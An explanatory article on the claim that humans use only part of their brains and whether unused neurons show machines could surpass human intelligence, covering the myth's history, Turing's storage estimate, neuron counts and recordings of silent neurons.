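# Do Unused Neurons in the Human Brain Show That Machines Can Be More Intelligent Than People?

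## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Many people believe that humans use only a small part of their brains, usually put at ten percent. Some of them reason that if human intelligence comes from a tenth of the brain's neurons, then intelligence far above the human level must be possible, and a machine that used all its parts would have it. Others conclude, more modestly, that a machine could match a person with much less hardware than a whole brain. Neuroscientists reject the ten-percent figure, but most neurons are quiet at any given moment, some fire very rarely, and some people live well with a good deal of brain tissue missing. Anyone can rebuild the argument about machines on one of these facts, so refuting the myth does not settle the matter.

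### Basic terms

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. It signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, or action potentials. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so the information lies mostly in when they occur and how often.

A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. In the McGovern Institute's *Do we only use 10 percent of our brain?*, MIT doctoral student Mila Halgren says some neurons fire once every few minutes or less often, and others fire hundreds of times per second.

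A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. That influence can make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, so a neuron may be quiet because other neurons are suppressing it.

The cortex is the brain's folded outer layer and is central to perception, language and reasoning. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is best known for coordinating movement, and it holds most of the brain's neurons. A percentage "of the brain" can therefore differ greatly depending on whether it refers to tissue, all neurons, or only neurons in the cortex.

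### Three meanings of "unused"

People who call a neuron unused may mean that it is silent at a given moment, that it is never active, or that a surgeon could remove it without loss. A neuron that is silent now may fire later, and its silence does not show that the brain could do without it.

The weakest claim is that some neurons are silent at a given moment. A neuron that responds to one particular face may stay silent for hours, then fire strongly when that face appears.

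"Never active" is a much stronger claim, and harder to establish than it sounds. Researchers call a living neuron silent when it produces no spikes, or almost none, while they are watching it, which may be for only minutes or hours of its lifetime.

Whether a neuron can be removed is a separate question, because it depends on what the rest of the brain can do afterwards. An active neuron may be removable because its neighbours carry the same signal or can learn to. Halgren gives the extreme case of young children who lose an entire hemisphere to surgery and whose remaining brain rewires to compensate. Such compensation does not show that the lost tissue had been doing nothing. According to Halgren, the brain uses everything it has and "can make do with less".

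All three involve the difference between capacity and use. Capacity is what a network could represent, store or compute with the parts it has, and use is what those parts contribute to its behaviour over a stated period. If readers open 300 of a town library's 50,000 books on a Tuesday, the day's use is 0.6 percent of the stock. That does not mean the librarian could throw out the other 49,700, or that anyone would be better informed if all 50,000 were open at once. Some of the stock may still be waste, such as duplicates and books that no one will ever want, but finding it takes more than Tuesday's count. The example shows only that a low rate of use and a surplus of capacity are separate findings. Whether the brain resembles a library in this respect is a question for evidence.

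### How potential became brain tissue

The ten-percent claim is usually traced to *The Energies of Men* (1907), by the American psychologist William James. He wrote that people make use of "only a small part of our possible mental and physical resources", but the lecture is about stamina and will. His evidence was the runner's second wind, the endurance that people discover in wars and shipwrecks, a friend's recovery through yoga, and an officer who kept working through scurvy at the siege of Delhi in 1857. James thought that this energy had some connection with the nervous system, but he added that its rises and falls "can not easily be translated into neural terms". He also gave no number. In *Do we really use only 10 percent of our brains?*, the psychologist Barry Beyerstein described a long search through James's popular writing that found no percentage and no claim about an amount of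 grey matter.

The ten percent figure came from people who were selling something. The film magazine Screenland (1926) carried an advertisement by the Pelman Institute of America, which sold mental training by post. The institute called it "a known fact" that most people use only a tenth of their brain power, and compared them to hundred-horsepower motors delivering ten, but it named no scientist. It said the other nine-tenths was wasted on daydreaming, wishing and fragments of thought. A few lines later, it said instead that neglected mental faculties waste away like the leg muscles of someone who has spent a year in bed. The two explanations do not fit together very well, but both have accompanied the claim ever since.

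Histories of the myth usually date its use in advertising later than this. The Psychologist's *Great myths of the brain*, an extract from a 2014 book by Christian Jarrett, repeats a date of 1944 for another Pelman advertisement. Another commonly cited source is the 1929 *World Almanac*, which contains a line crediting scientists and psychologists with the view that "we use only about TEN PERCENT of our brain power". The line was very likely part of an advertisement rather than a statement by the almanac's editors, since the owner of a copy, who describes it in Stuff Nobody Cares About's *The 1929 World Almanac*, found more than seventy pages of advertisements at the front. One reader asked the owner to confirm the wording with a photograph, but no answer appears.

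The journalist Lowell Thomas linked James to the ten percent figure in 1936, writing in a preface to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People* that James "used to say" that the average person develops only ten percent of his latent mental ability. James did often say that people realise only a small part of their potential, but Beyerstein never found him putting a percentage on it. Thomas was also still writing about ability rather than the brain. Beyerstein suggests that self-help authors gradually went from saying we use ten percent of our capacity to saying we use ten percent of our brain, and that Carnegie's enormous readership spread the claim.

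Laboratory work was a second source of confusion. In 1870 the German physicians Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig found that applying a mild current to one region of an animal's cortex made parts of its body move. Macmillan's *The Cerebral Cortex* describes this experiment as the discovery of the motor cortex. Investigators came to call other regions "silent cortex" because stimulating them produced no visible response. Neuroscientists now call much of this territory association cortex and connect it with the most sophisticated things people do. In *Using More Than 10 Percent of Our Brain*, the psychologists David Myers and Nathan DeWall argue that this lack of response helped create the false idea that most brain cells are unused. Beyerstein adds that when early researchers admitted they didn't know what most of the brain did, the public may have taken them to mean that it did nothing.

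Some accounts trace the myth to Wilder Penfield, the neurosurgeon who mapped the cortex of awake epilepsy patients in the 1930s and found spots where electrical stimulation had no effect. He probably did not originate it, because Pelman's one-tenth figure was in print by 1926, and unresponsive areas at the front of the brain were already known by 1890, when the British neurologist David Ferrier lectured on cerebral localisation. The most famous attribution is to Albert Einstein, who supposedly told a reporter that he owed his genius to using his whole brain. When Beyerstein asked the Albert Einstein Archives, the staff could find no record of the remark.

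The claim has remained popular despite this. In the 2011 film *Limitless*, a character says that people can use only twenty percent of their brains and offers a pill that lets them use the rest. The poster for *Lucy* (2014) used the ten percent figure. Jarrett cites a 2012 survey in which 48 percent of 137 teachers in England and 46 percent of 105 in the Netherlands believed the claim. In an earlier Brazilian survey, 59 percent of college-educated respondents believed it, as did 6 percent of a comparison group of 35 neuroscientists.

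### Why neuroscientists reject idle regions

Brain scans are partly responsible for the belief, but they are also strong evidence against it. A typical published image shows a grey brain with a few coloured patches. *Pre-service Science Teachers' Neuroscience Literacy*, a study of misconceptions among trainee teachers, lists as a standard fallacy the inference that only the coloured areas are active. The colours mark where activity during a task differs from a baseline, and the baseline is high. *From Anomalies to Essential Scientific Revolution?*, a history of research on the brain's spontaneous activity, reports the neurologist Marcus Raichle's estimate that responses to tasks increase the brain's energy consumption by no more than about five percent. The uncoloured areas are still active at roughly their ordinary rate. A scan cannot pick out single neurons, because each point in the image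 averages over a great many of them. Imaging therefore rules out idle regions, but not idle cells scattered among active ones.

Brain injuries are also good evidence against a large reserve of spare tissue. Beyerstein wrote that strokes and head wounds had revealed no area that can be destroyed without leaving the patient with some deficit, and that losing far less than ninety percent of the brain is catastrophic. These injuries do not show that every neuron in a region is necessary.

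The evidence from electrical stimulation is less clear-cut than popular rebuttals suggest, because some of the cortex is silent in the old sense: patients notice nothing when it is stimulated. Fox, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, collected first-person reports after stimulation at 1,537 cortical sites in 67 patients. The patients seldom noticed anything when the current went into networks that serve the most abstract kinds of thought, as Fox explains in a companion essay, *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience*. Beyerstein therefore went too far in claiming that surgeons probing the brain had found no dormant spots where the current failed to produce a perception, an emotion or a movement.

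Electrical stimulation is crude, and a brain region can be active in ordinary life even if stimulating it produces no effect that the patient can report. Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, worked with patients who had electrodes in the insula, a part of the cortex hidden in a deep fold at the side of the brain. At its front tip, 81 of 93 stimulated sites (87 percent) produced no reportable effect, although the current was as strong as at the responsive sites nearby. The researchers then recorded from the insula while patients did an attention task, clicking a mouse for common images and holding back for rare ones. On the rare trials, activity rose more at the front tip than in any other part of the insula.

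### Turing's estimate

A related but more careful claim than the ten-percent one comes from a more reputable source, Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in typed conversation, and asked how much storage a machine would need to play it well. He reported that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits (each a single 0 or 1). He inclined to the lower values and believed that the higher kinds of thinking used "only a very small fraction" of this capacity. He thought visual impressions probably filled most of it.

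Turing added that he would be surprised if satisfactory play took more than 10⁹ binary digits, "at any rate against a blind man", a condition that means the machine would not need to match a person's store of visual memories. That is about 125 megabytes, half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It is a tenth of his lowest estimate for the brain and a millionth of his highest.

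From this he inferred that hardware would not be the main obstacle. A store of 10⁷ digits was already practicable in 1950, and the machine parts he compared to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, giving what he called a "margin of safety". He thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". Turing estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, again producing roughly 10⁹ digits. He wanted a faster method, and suggested building a simple machine with a mind like a child's and then educating it.

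Turing was writing about storage and made no claim about how many neurons fire. He thought the rest of the brain stored visual impressions, so he did not describe it as idle. His fraction was a guess for which he cited no measurement, and he began that part of the paper by warning that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature."

### Three versions of the argument

People argue from unused neurons to machine intelligence in at least three ways, often switching between them without noticing. The differences are easier to see when the arguments are written out as premises and conclusions than when they come up in conversation.

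The spare-capacity version is the ten-percent myth applied to machines:

1. Humans leave most of their neurons idle.
2. Idle neurons are capacity that would add to intelligence if they worked.
3. Engineers can build a system that uses all of its units.
4. So a system with as many units as a brain has neurons, all of them in use, would be more intelligent than a person.

The small-fraction version descends from Turing:

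1. The higher kinds of thinking need only a small part of the brain's capacity.
2. A machine built to think needs the capacity for thinking and can do without the rest.
3. So a machine needs less than a whole brain's capacity to match a person at thinking.

The best-known support for the energy-limit version is the neuroscientist Peter Lennie's 2003 estimate that the brain's energy supply can keep only about one percent of the cortex's neurons substantially active at once.

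1. The brain lacks the power to run more than a small share of its neurons hard at the same time.
2. This shortage holds human intelligence below what the same neurons could otherwise achieve.
3. Engineers can supply a machine with far more power.
4. So a machine could be more intelligent than a person.

The three versions of the argument use "unused" in different senses. The small-fraction version requires that most of the brain's capacity could be removed without impairing thinking, even if eyesight or balance suffered. Unlike the other two, it implies only that human-level machines could be built with less computing power, and gives no reason to expect machines to exceed that level. The energy-limit version requires only that most neurons be silent at any given moment, even if every one of them is indispensable over a week. The spare-capacity version requires neurons that contribute little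 or nothing over the long run but would contribute something if put to work. Momentary silence is not enough for this version, because neurons that take turns are all already in use.

The spare-capacity and energy-limit versions both start from quiet neurons and conclude that intelligence above the human level is possible, which is probably why people treat them as one argument. But the spare-capacity version assumes that the brain has a reserve its owner has failed to use, which made it very useful to the Pelman Institute for promoting its correspondence courses. The energy-limit version assumes that the brain already uses all the energy it has, so such a course would not help. Anyone who wants to use both versions has to specify which neurons are quiet because the brain wastes them and which are quiet because it lacks the energy to run them.

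## How many neurons does the human brain have, and where are they?

Every version of the argument depends on a fraction of the brain's neurons, so it needs a total. For years the usual figure was 100 billion, though nobody had counted them. The Brazilian neuroscientist Roberto Lent had already published a book titled *One Hundred Billion Neurons* when a postdoc in his laboratory asked him for the evidence. In IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have*, Lent recalls that they searched the literature and found no sound experiment behind the number, only estimates ranging from 75 to 125 billion.

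His colleague Suzana Herculano-Houzel reports in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that the two of them asked senior neuroscientists in 2007 how many cells the brain has. Most were confident that it has about 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support and maintain the neurons, but none could name an original source. She suspects that the glial figure contributed to the ten-percent myth, since people who hear that neurons are a tenth of the brain's cells can easily conclude that they use a tenth of their brains. The glial figure was also wrong, as neurons turned out to be about half of the cells.

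### Slices and soup

The older way to count neurons, called stereology, is to cut the tissue into thin slices, stain them, count the cells inside small sampling boxes under a microscope, and scale up to the volume of the whole structure. It works well where neurons are spread fairly evenly, but their density varies greatly across the brain, so counting a whole brain requires an enormous number of samples. In Scientific American's *Lessons from Making Brain Soup*, Herculano-Houzel writes that doing it properly for a large brain "would take forever".

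She and Lent got round the problem by destroying the structure that caused it. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, turns the brain into a liquid with the same density of cell nuclei everywhere, so that a few drops can represent the whole. It relies on the fact that each brain cell has one nucleus. For a human brain, the work takes four to six weeks:

1. Researchers harden the brain in a preservative, cut it into regions, and process each region separately.
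2. They grind the tissue in detergent. The detergent dissolves the cell membranes, but the hardened nuclei survive.
3. They shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly through it.
4. They add a dye that makes DNA glow, put a small sample in a chamber of known volume, and count the nuclei under a microscope. Multiplying the density of nuclei by the total volume of liquid gives the number of cells in the region.
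5. They treat another sample with an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in glial cells. They examine at least 500 nuclei and record what share of them carry the label. Multiplying that share by the number of cells gives the number of neurons.

In the cerebellum, for example, the first human study found 85.1 billion cells. About 81 percent of the nuclei carried the label, which gives 69 billion neurons.

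The label misses a few kinds of neuron, including Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry signals out of the cerebellar cortex, so the method counts them as something else. This hardly affects the total, because the cerebellum has only about 28 million Purkinje cells among tens of billions of neurons. A more serious limitation is that the soup doesn't show where in a region each neuron was. Slices preserve the anatomy, and researchers can return to the same brain with new questions.

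### The 86 billion figure

Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, applied the method to the brains of four men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died of non-neurological causes without cognitive impairment. Lent and Herculano-Houzel led the work. The brains had an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a range from 78.8 to 95.4 billion, and 84.6 billion other cells. The neurons were distributed very differently from the tissue:

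| Region | Share of brain mass | Neurons (billions) | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter beneath it | 82% | 16.3 | 19% |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 | 80% |
| Rest of the brain | 8% | 0.7 | under 1% |

White matter is mainly the long fibres that connect neurons. The "rest" includes the thalamus and most of the brainstem. The team left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because it had been cut at different levels during the autopsies.

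These results for the cortex fit reasonably well with slice counts. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, review a study of 94 Danish brains that found averages of about 19 billion neurons in women and 23 billion in men in the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up nearly all of the human cortex. Individuals ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion, so the four men's average of 16.3 billion is low but plausible.

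The counts disagree more for the cerebellum. A slice study of 19 men found 109 billion granule cells, the tiny neurons that make up nearly all of the cerebellum's total, which is 40 billion more than the soup method found. Adding the slice counts would give a man's brain roughly 130 billion neurons. But slice counts also disagree with one another, and a 1975 count put the cerebellum at 70 billion. Herculano-Houzel notes in Scientific American that laboratories at Vanderbilt University and the University of Nevada, Reno, got comparable results from soup and slices where both methods are easy to apply, but the whole human cerebellum is not such a case.

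### Five more brains, and a dispute

The same method later produced a much lower number. *Cell number changes in Alzheimer’s disease relate to dementia* (Andrade-Moraes, Oliveira-Pinto and colleagues, 2013) compared the brains of Alzheimer's patients with five from women aged 71 to 84 who had died without cognitive impairment. The five healthy brains averaged 67.3 billion neurons. The highest count among the women, 72.1 billion, was below the lowest among the men.

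The Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely put the two studies side by side. Goriely (2025), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked how well samples this small can pin down the average for a population. The standard tool is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true average. The formula is

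mean ± t × s / √n

where n is the number of brains, s is the standard deviation (a measure of how much the brains differ from one another), and t is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. It would be 1.96 for a very large sample, but it is 3.182 for four brains and 2.776 for five. With counts in billions, this gives:

- **Men:** 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1 / √4, or 86.1 ± 13. The average lies between about 73 and 99 billion.
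- **Women:** 67.3 ± 2.776 × 4.6 / √5, or 67.3 ± 6. The average lies between about 61 and 73 billion.

These ranges are for the average, and individual brains vary more widely. The calculation assumes that neuron counts follow a bell curve, but four or five brains are too few to check this.

Goriely considered five explanations for the gap of nearly 19 billion between the men's and women's averages and found none satisfactory. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against the women's 1,291. If neurons increased in proportion to weight, correcting for this would raise the women's average to 78.6 billion and close more than half of the gap. But among the five women, the lightest brain (1,014 grams) had more neurons than the heaviest (1,403 grams), with 72 billion against 63.3 billion. He also found no evidence that men and women with brains of the same weight have different numbers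 of neurons.

Age does not seem to explain the gap any better. In the Danish brains, the neocortex had about ten percent fewer neurons at 93 than at 18, but most of the gap is in the cerebellum, where the slice study found no overall loss with age. In the elderly women Andrade-Moraes and colleagues studied, the cerebellum held 78 to 80 percent of all neurons, or 52 to 54 billion in the healthy group, compared with 69 billion in the men.

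Herculano-Houzel and others suggested in 2015 that people may differ by 25 percent or more in how many neurons they have. Goriely replied that differences this large should have appeared within each study as well as between them. This is a fair point, but groups of four and five people may be too small to reliably show such differences, and the Danish study did find more than a twofold range in the number of neurons in the neocortex.

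His last possible explanation is systematic error, in which small differences in dissection, drying or the delay after death push all of one study's counts in the same direction. The later team did use different procedures, counting only the left half of each brain and doubling the result, and grinding the tissue by machine. Nobody has shown that either change lowered the counts.

Lent, whose laboratory took part in both studies, defended the familiar figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stressed how difficult it is to work with human brains after death and how much the count depends on a label that marks all neurons and nothing else, and he recommended using the number cautiously. Christopher von Bartheld, an anatomist who has reviewed the history of cell counting, also wrote a reply. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human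 Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he agreed that it would be absurd to say that every brain has exactly 86 billion neurons but still thought rough estimates were worth having.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. "Around 86 billion" fits the four men well but the five women badly, and the average of all nine brains is about 76 billion. Until someone counts more brains, 60 to 100 billion is a safer summary of the soup counts. The true number may be even higher, because the slice counts for the cerebellum are larger.

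This uncertainty is unlikely to affect arguments from unused neurons, for or against machine intelligence. A billion active neurons would be 1 percent of a brain with 100 billion neurons and 1.7 percent of one with 60 billion.

### A fraction of what?

Choosing the wrong region causes much larger errors. Peter Lennie's one-percent limit on active neurons applies only to the cortex. One percent of the cortex's 16 billion neurons is 160 million, or about 0.2 percent of the neurons in the whole brain. Applying the limit to the whole brain would give 860 million, more than five times too many.

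The ten-percent claim is just as ambiguous. A tenth of the brain's neurons is 8.6 billion, which is more than half of the neurons in the cortex or an eighth of those in the cerebellum. If a person's entire cortex could be fully active while the rest of the brain was switched off, that person would be using 19 percent of their neurons but 82 percent of their brain by weight.

The two percentages differ so much because granule cells are very small. A gram of cerebellum has about 34 times as many neurons as a gram of cortex and white matter together, and about 17 times as many as a gram of cortex alone. The few people born without a cerebellum therefore lack most of the usual neurons but only about a tenth of the usual brain tissue.

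The cerebellum's share of the brain's neurons is better established than the total. It was 80 percent in the four men, nearly the same in the elderly women, and about 83 percent based on the slice counts. The dispute over the 86 billion figure, whatever its cause, barely affects the conclusion that about four in five neurons are in the cerebellum.

The small-fraction version of the argument is about the part of the brain that does the higher kinds of thinking, so it requires a finer division than this. A natural candidate is the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which contributes to planning and reasoning. Herculano-Houzel's group found that it has about 8 percent of the cortex's neurons, or roughly 1.3 billion. Walløe and colleagues give about 6.5 billion, close to a third of the neocortex. They included the whole frontal lobe except the motor cortex, so much of the fivefold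 difference probably comes from where each group drew the boundary.

On the lower count, the prefrontal cortex has 1.5 percent of the brain's neurons. This is consistent with Turing's "very small fraction", but it does not show that the prefrontal cortex could think by itself. The region processes input from the rest of the brain, and a machine would need equivalent input.

### Synapses

If what a brain can store depends largely on its synapses, the number of synapses may be a better measure of its capacity than the number of neurons, but it is much less certain.

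The most useful estimate of the number of synapses covers only the neocortex. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), a summary of slice-based research, puts the total there at about 150 trillion. That is an average of about 7,000 synapses per neuron using the slice-based count of roughly 21 billion neocortical neurons, or about 9,000 using the soup method's count of 16 billion.

Popular accounts often give much larger totals for the number of synapses in the whole brain. Aberlin's *Special Delivery*, a column in the magazine The Scientist, gives a quadrillion. If the neocortex has 150 trillion, the other 850 trillion must be elsewhere, mostly in the cerebellum. The neurons there would need an average of about 12,000 synapses each, more than the much larger neurons of the cortex have. Granule cells are unlikely to have that many, so a quadrillion is probably too high. A few hundred trillion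 is more plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the number of neurons.

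## How many neurons are active at any moment, and do some never fire?

Researchers can count neurons in a dead brain, but they have to measure activity in a living one, where they can follow only a tiny sample of cells. The best direct counts of active neurons come from the cortex of awake rats and mice. When a rat hears a sound, fewer than one in twenty neurons in its auditory cortex fire strongly at any instant. In the part of a mouse's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers, about one neuron in eight does not fire during a recording. One neuroscientist has argued that most neurons never fire. That would supply the first premise of the spare-capacity version of the argument, but the evidence does not support a claim that strong.

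### Three ways to record a neuron

An extracellular electrode is a fine wire or silicon probe placed between cells that detects the voltage changes from nearby spikes. In *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, the farthest neuron that produced a large signal was only 48 micrometres away, about a twentieth of a millimetre. One electrode often picks up several neurons, so software sorts the spikes by shape and assigns each group to a cell. A neuron that doesn't fire goes undetected, and one that fires rarely may produce too few spikes for the software to identify it. Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues (2012), in *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, tested this on simulated recordings. With up to 20 neurons in the signal, the number that the software identified correctly levelled off at about 8 to 10. In crowded recordings, the software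 was twice as likely to miss slow-firing neurons as fast-firing ones.

Experimenters used to make this bias worse. According to Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, they moved a single metal electrode slowly through the cortex until they found a cell that was spiking vigorously. Researchers now insert modern probes without first searching for active cells, which reduces the bias, but the probes still cannot detect a cell that stays silent.

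Cell-attached recording avoids the problem. The researcher lowers a glass pipette into the brain and watches the pipette's electrical resistance, which rises when the tip touches a cell. This method finds neurons whether or not they are firing, but only one at a time, so the samples are small.

Calcium imaging follows many neurons at once. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers give the cells an indicator that glows more brightly as calcium rises, and film them through a microscope. Quiet cells are visible too, but a single spike may produce a flash too faint to detect. In *Neural Activity in Barrel Cortex Underlying Vibrissa-Based Object Localization in Mice*, O'Connor, Peron and colleagues (2010) filmed mouse cortex this way and could reliably detect only bursts of about three or more spikes. Their microscope also reached only the upper layers of the cortex. Using pipettes,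 they measured a median firing rate of 0.18 spikes per second there, compared with 9.13 in layer 5, which is deeper. Imaging only the upper layers can therefore make the whole cortex look quieter than it is.

Electrode recordings can overstate or understate how active neurons are, depending on how researchers treat the cells the electrodes miss. If they ignore those cells, the average neuron looks busier than it is. If they estimate how many neurons were within range and count all the missing ones as silent, the brain looks almost inactive. This may help explain why, as *Validating silicon polytrodes* describes, optical methods had suggested that about half of neurons were active, while electrical methods had suggested fewer than a tenth.

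### What happens in a rat's auditory cortex

Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, used cell-attached recording to find out what share of neurons respond to an ordinary sound. They recorded from 166 neurons in 25 awake rats whose heads were held still. Most of the sounds were tones lasting a tenth of a second, but some neurons were also tested with sweeps, bursts of noise, or animal sounds. The team used much the same sounds for each neuron, whereas many earlier researchers had searched for the sound that made each neuron respond most strongly.

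They divided the responses into windows of 50 milliseconds. In any window, about 10 percent of neurons fired detectably faster than they had before the sound, and a smaller share fired more slowly. Fewer than 5 percent responded strongly, meaning that their firing rate rose by more than 20 spikes per second, which is only about one extra spike per window. Half of the neurons showed no detectable response to any tone.

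This does not mean that half of the neurons were silent, because an unresponsive neuron was one whose firing did not change when the sound came on. Without any sound, the median firing rate across the sample was 2.8 spikes per second. Every neuron in the sample fired at least once, because the researchers left out any cell that never did, in case it was a glial cell. The study therefore cannot show how many neurons never fire. It does show that the quiet neurons could generally fire quickly, since the shortest gap between two spikes in the typical neuron was 4 milliseconds. Hromádka and colleagues also pointed out that each neuron might fire strongly in response to the right sound.

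### The fraction depends on the window

Fifty milliseconds is so short that even a fairly active neuron will usually be silent for all of it. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a neuron fires at random, with an average rate of r spikes per second, and that each spike is independent of the others. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The probability that the neuron stays silent for T seconds is

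e^(−rT)

where e is about 2.718. For a neuron that averages 0.1 spikes per second, the probability of silence is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent, in a one-second window. In a one-minute window it is e^(−6), or about 0.25 percent. The table gives the chance of seeing no spikes at three average rates, the highest of which is the rats' median.

| Spikes per second | 50 milliseconds | 1 second | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
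|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 87% | 6% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 90% | 0.25% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 99.95% | 99% | 55% | 0.25% |

If every neuron in a brain fired at an average of 0.1 spikes per second, slightly under 10 percent of them would fire in a given second and 99.75 percent in a given minute. Measured over one second, this brain would appear to fit the ten-percent myth, even though none of its neurons would be idle.

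Levenstein and Okun call the Poisson process a crude approximation of real firing, because a neuron's recent spikes affect its chance of firing again and its rate changes over time. Some neurons also fire in bursts, which leave longer silences between them. If the neuron averaging 0.1 spikes per second always fired in bursts of five, it would produce a burst every 50 seconds on average and be silent in about 30 percent of one-minute windows instead of 0.25 percent. Whatever the pattern, the share of neurons that counts as active grows as the window gets longer, so a figure such as "five percent of neurons" means little without a window and a minimum rate.

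### A minority of neurons produces most of the spikes

Neurons fire at very unequal rates. In the rats, 16 percent of neurons produced half of all the spikes. A few very active cells pulled the mean rate up to 4.9 spikes per second, well above the median of 2.8.

O'Connor and colleagues found an even more uneven distribution in mice performing a task. The mice had to feel for a small pole with their whiskers and lick a spout for water if the pole was in the right place. As they did this, the researchers made cell-attached recordings from 106 neurons in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. The mean rate was 7.4 spikes per second, but the median was 1.5. Forty-four percent of the neurons fired less than once per second, 11 percent fired more than 20 times per second, and the most active tenth produced about half of the spikes. Fourteen neurons, or 13 percent, were silent,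 and 11 of them were in the upper layers.

Using these data, Levenstein and Okun estimated how firing rates are spread across a column of a mouse's sensory cortex:

- About 15 percent of neurons are silent, which they define as fewer than 0.01 spikes per second.
- About 25 percent fire between 0.01 and 1 times per second.
- About 25 percent fire more than 10 times per second.

That leaves roughly 35 percent between 1 and 10 spikes per second.

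Such a lopsided distribution can arise even if all the neurons are of one kind. A neuron fires when its internal voltage reaches a threshold. Some of its inputs push the voltage up and others push it down, and in the cortex they nearly cancel out. The voltage therefore tends to hover below the threshold, and a chance fluctuation occasionally carries it over. A neuron whose average voltage is slightly closer to the threshold will cross it much more often. Levenstein and Okun explain that a bell-shaped spread of voltages can therefore produce a very uneven spread of firing rates. The quiet cells may be at the low end of a continuous range.

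Differences in firing rate between neurons may also persist. Neurons that fire quickly when an animal is awake tend to fire quickly when it sleeps, and slow ones tend to remain slow. Different cortical neurons are active at different times, but some are active far more often than others.

The pattern also varies between regions. Levenstein and Okun found that firing is spread most evenly in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and least evenly in parts of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. In one of those parts, the dentate gyrus, electrode recordings from foraging rodents showed only a tiny minority of the main cells active, as *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* recounts.

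### The "dark matter" argument

The case for large numbers of silent neurons began with recordings that detected fewer cells than expected. In *Intracellular features predicted by extracellular recordings in the hippocampus in vivo*, Henze, Borhegyi and colleagues (2000) calculated that a tetrode, a bundle of four fine wires, should pick up some signal from about 1,000 neurons in the hippocampus, and that 60 to 100 of these should produce spikes large enough to tell apart. Tetrodes usually find about six. Henze and colleagues concluded that a large percentage of the region's main cells must be silent in any given behavioural condition.

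If electrodes detect six neurons where there should be 60 to 100, they miss at least 90 percent. Levenstein and Okun trace the phrase "dark matter" for these undetected cells to Shoham and colleagues, who borrowed it in 2006 from astronomy, where it means matter that telescopes cannot see. Shoham's group argued that many neurons fire very rarely, or only in response to very specific stimuli, and that ordinary electrodes miss them. This could be true even if every neuron fires at some point. If it is, neuroscientists have based much of their picture of the brain on an unrepresentative minority of more active cells.

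In 2019, Saak Ovsepian, then at the Czech National Institute of Mental Health, made a much stronger claim. In *The Dark Matter Of The Brain Lights Up!*, a short account of that work, Ovsepian wrote that 60 to 90 percent of neurons in anaesthetised and awake animals are "permanently silent" or fire extremely sparsely. Ovsepian proposed that many of them belong to old circuits that evolution switched off but never removed. Inhibition from other neurons keeps them quiet, and disease or injury can sometimes lift that inhibition. On this view, the brain does have a large reserve of neurons.

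Ovsepian's estimate combines neurons that rarely fire and neurons that never fire into one percentage, so readers cannot tell how many are supposed to never fire.

The missing cells also have more ordinary explanations. The simulations by Pedreira and colleagues show that sorting software overlooks neurons even when they fire. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* adds that an electrode can damage the tissue around it and that the body of a probe can block signals. Better equipment has already found some of the missing neurons. The Neuropixels probe is a silicon needle covered in recording sites. Medical Design Briefs reports that a version with smaller, more densely packed sites detected twice as many cells in the mouse visual cortex as earlier versions, so the earlier versions must have missed neurons that were firing.

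Levenstein and Okun consider dark matter a "non-problem". Anatomical estimates suggest that a Neuropixels probe has about twice as many neurons within range as the software identifies. But the recordings also contain spikes that the software cannot assign to any cell, typically 20 to 50 percent as many as it can assign. Slow-firing neurons could account for both the unassigned spikes and the missing cells.

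The cell-attached recordings are even better evidence because they do not depend on estimates of missing cells. O'Connor and colleagues found 14 silent neurons out of 106. If those 106 are a random sample, the true share of silent neurons in that part of the cortex is probably between 8 and 21 percent, far below Ovsepian's 60 to 90 percent.

Even those 14 neurons may not have been permanently silent. The recordings show only that each fired less than about once every two minutes on average. A neuron firing at that rate would still produce around 700 spikes a day.

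Testing only a few stimuli creates a similar difficulty. In *Silent Neurons*, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic replied to Ovsepian by imagining an experiment on twelve neurons. Each stimulus activates two or three of them, and by the end five have not responded to any. A more varied set of stimuli might activate those five. Nobody has played a rat every sound it could hear, so Neuroskeptic puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that some neurons never respond. Neuroskeptic also quotes a passage in which Ovsepian cites the rat experiment by Hromádka and colleagues as evidence of silence. That experiment is a poor example because every neuron in it fired.

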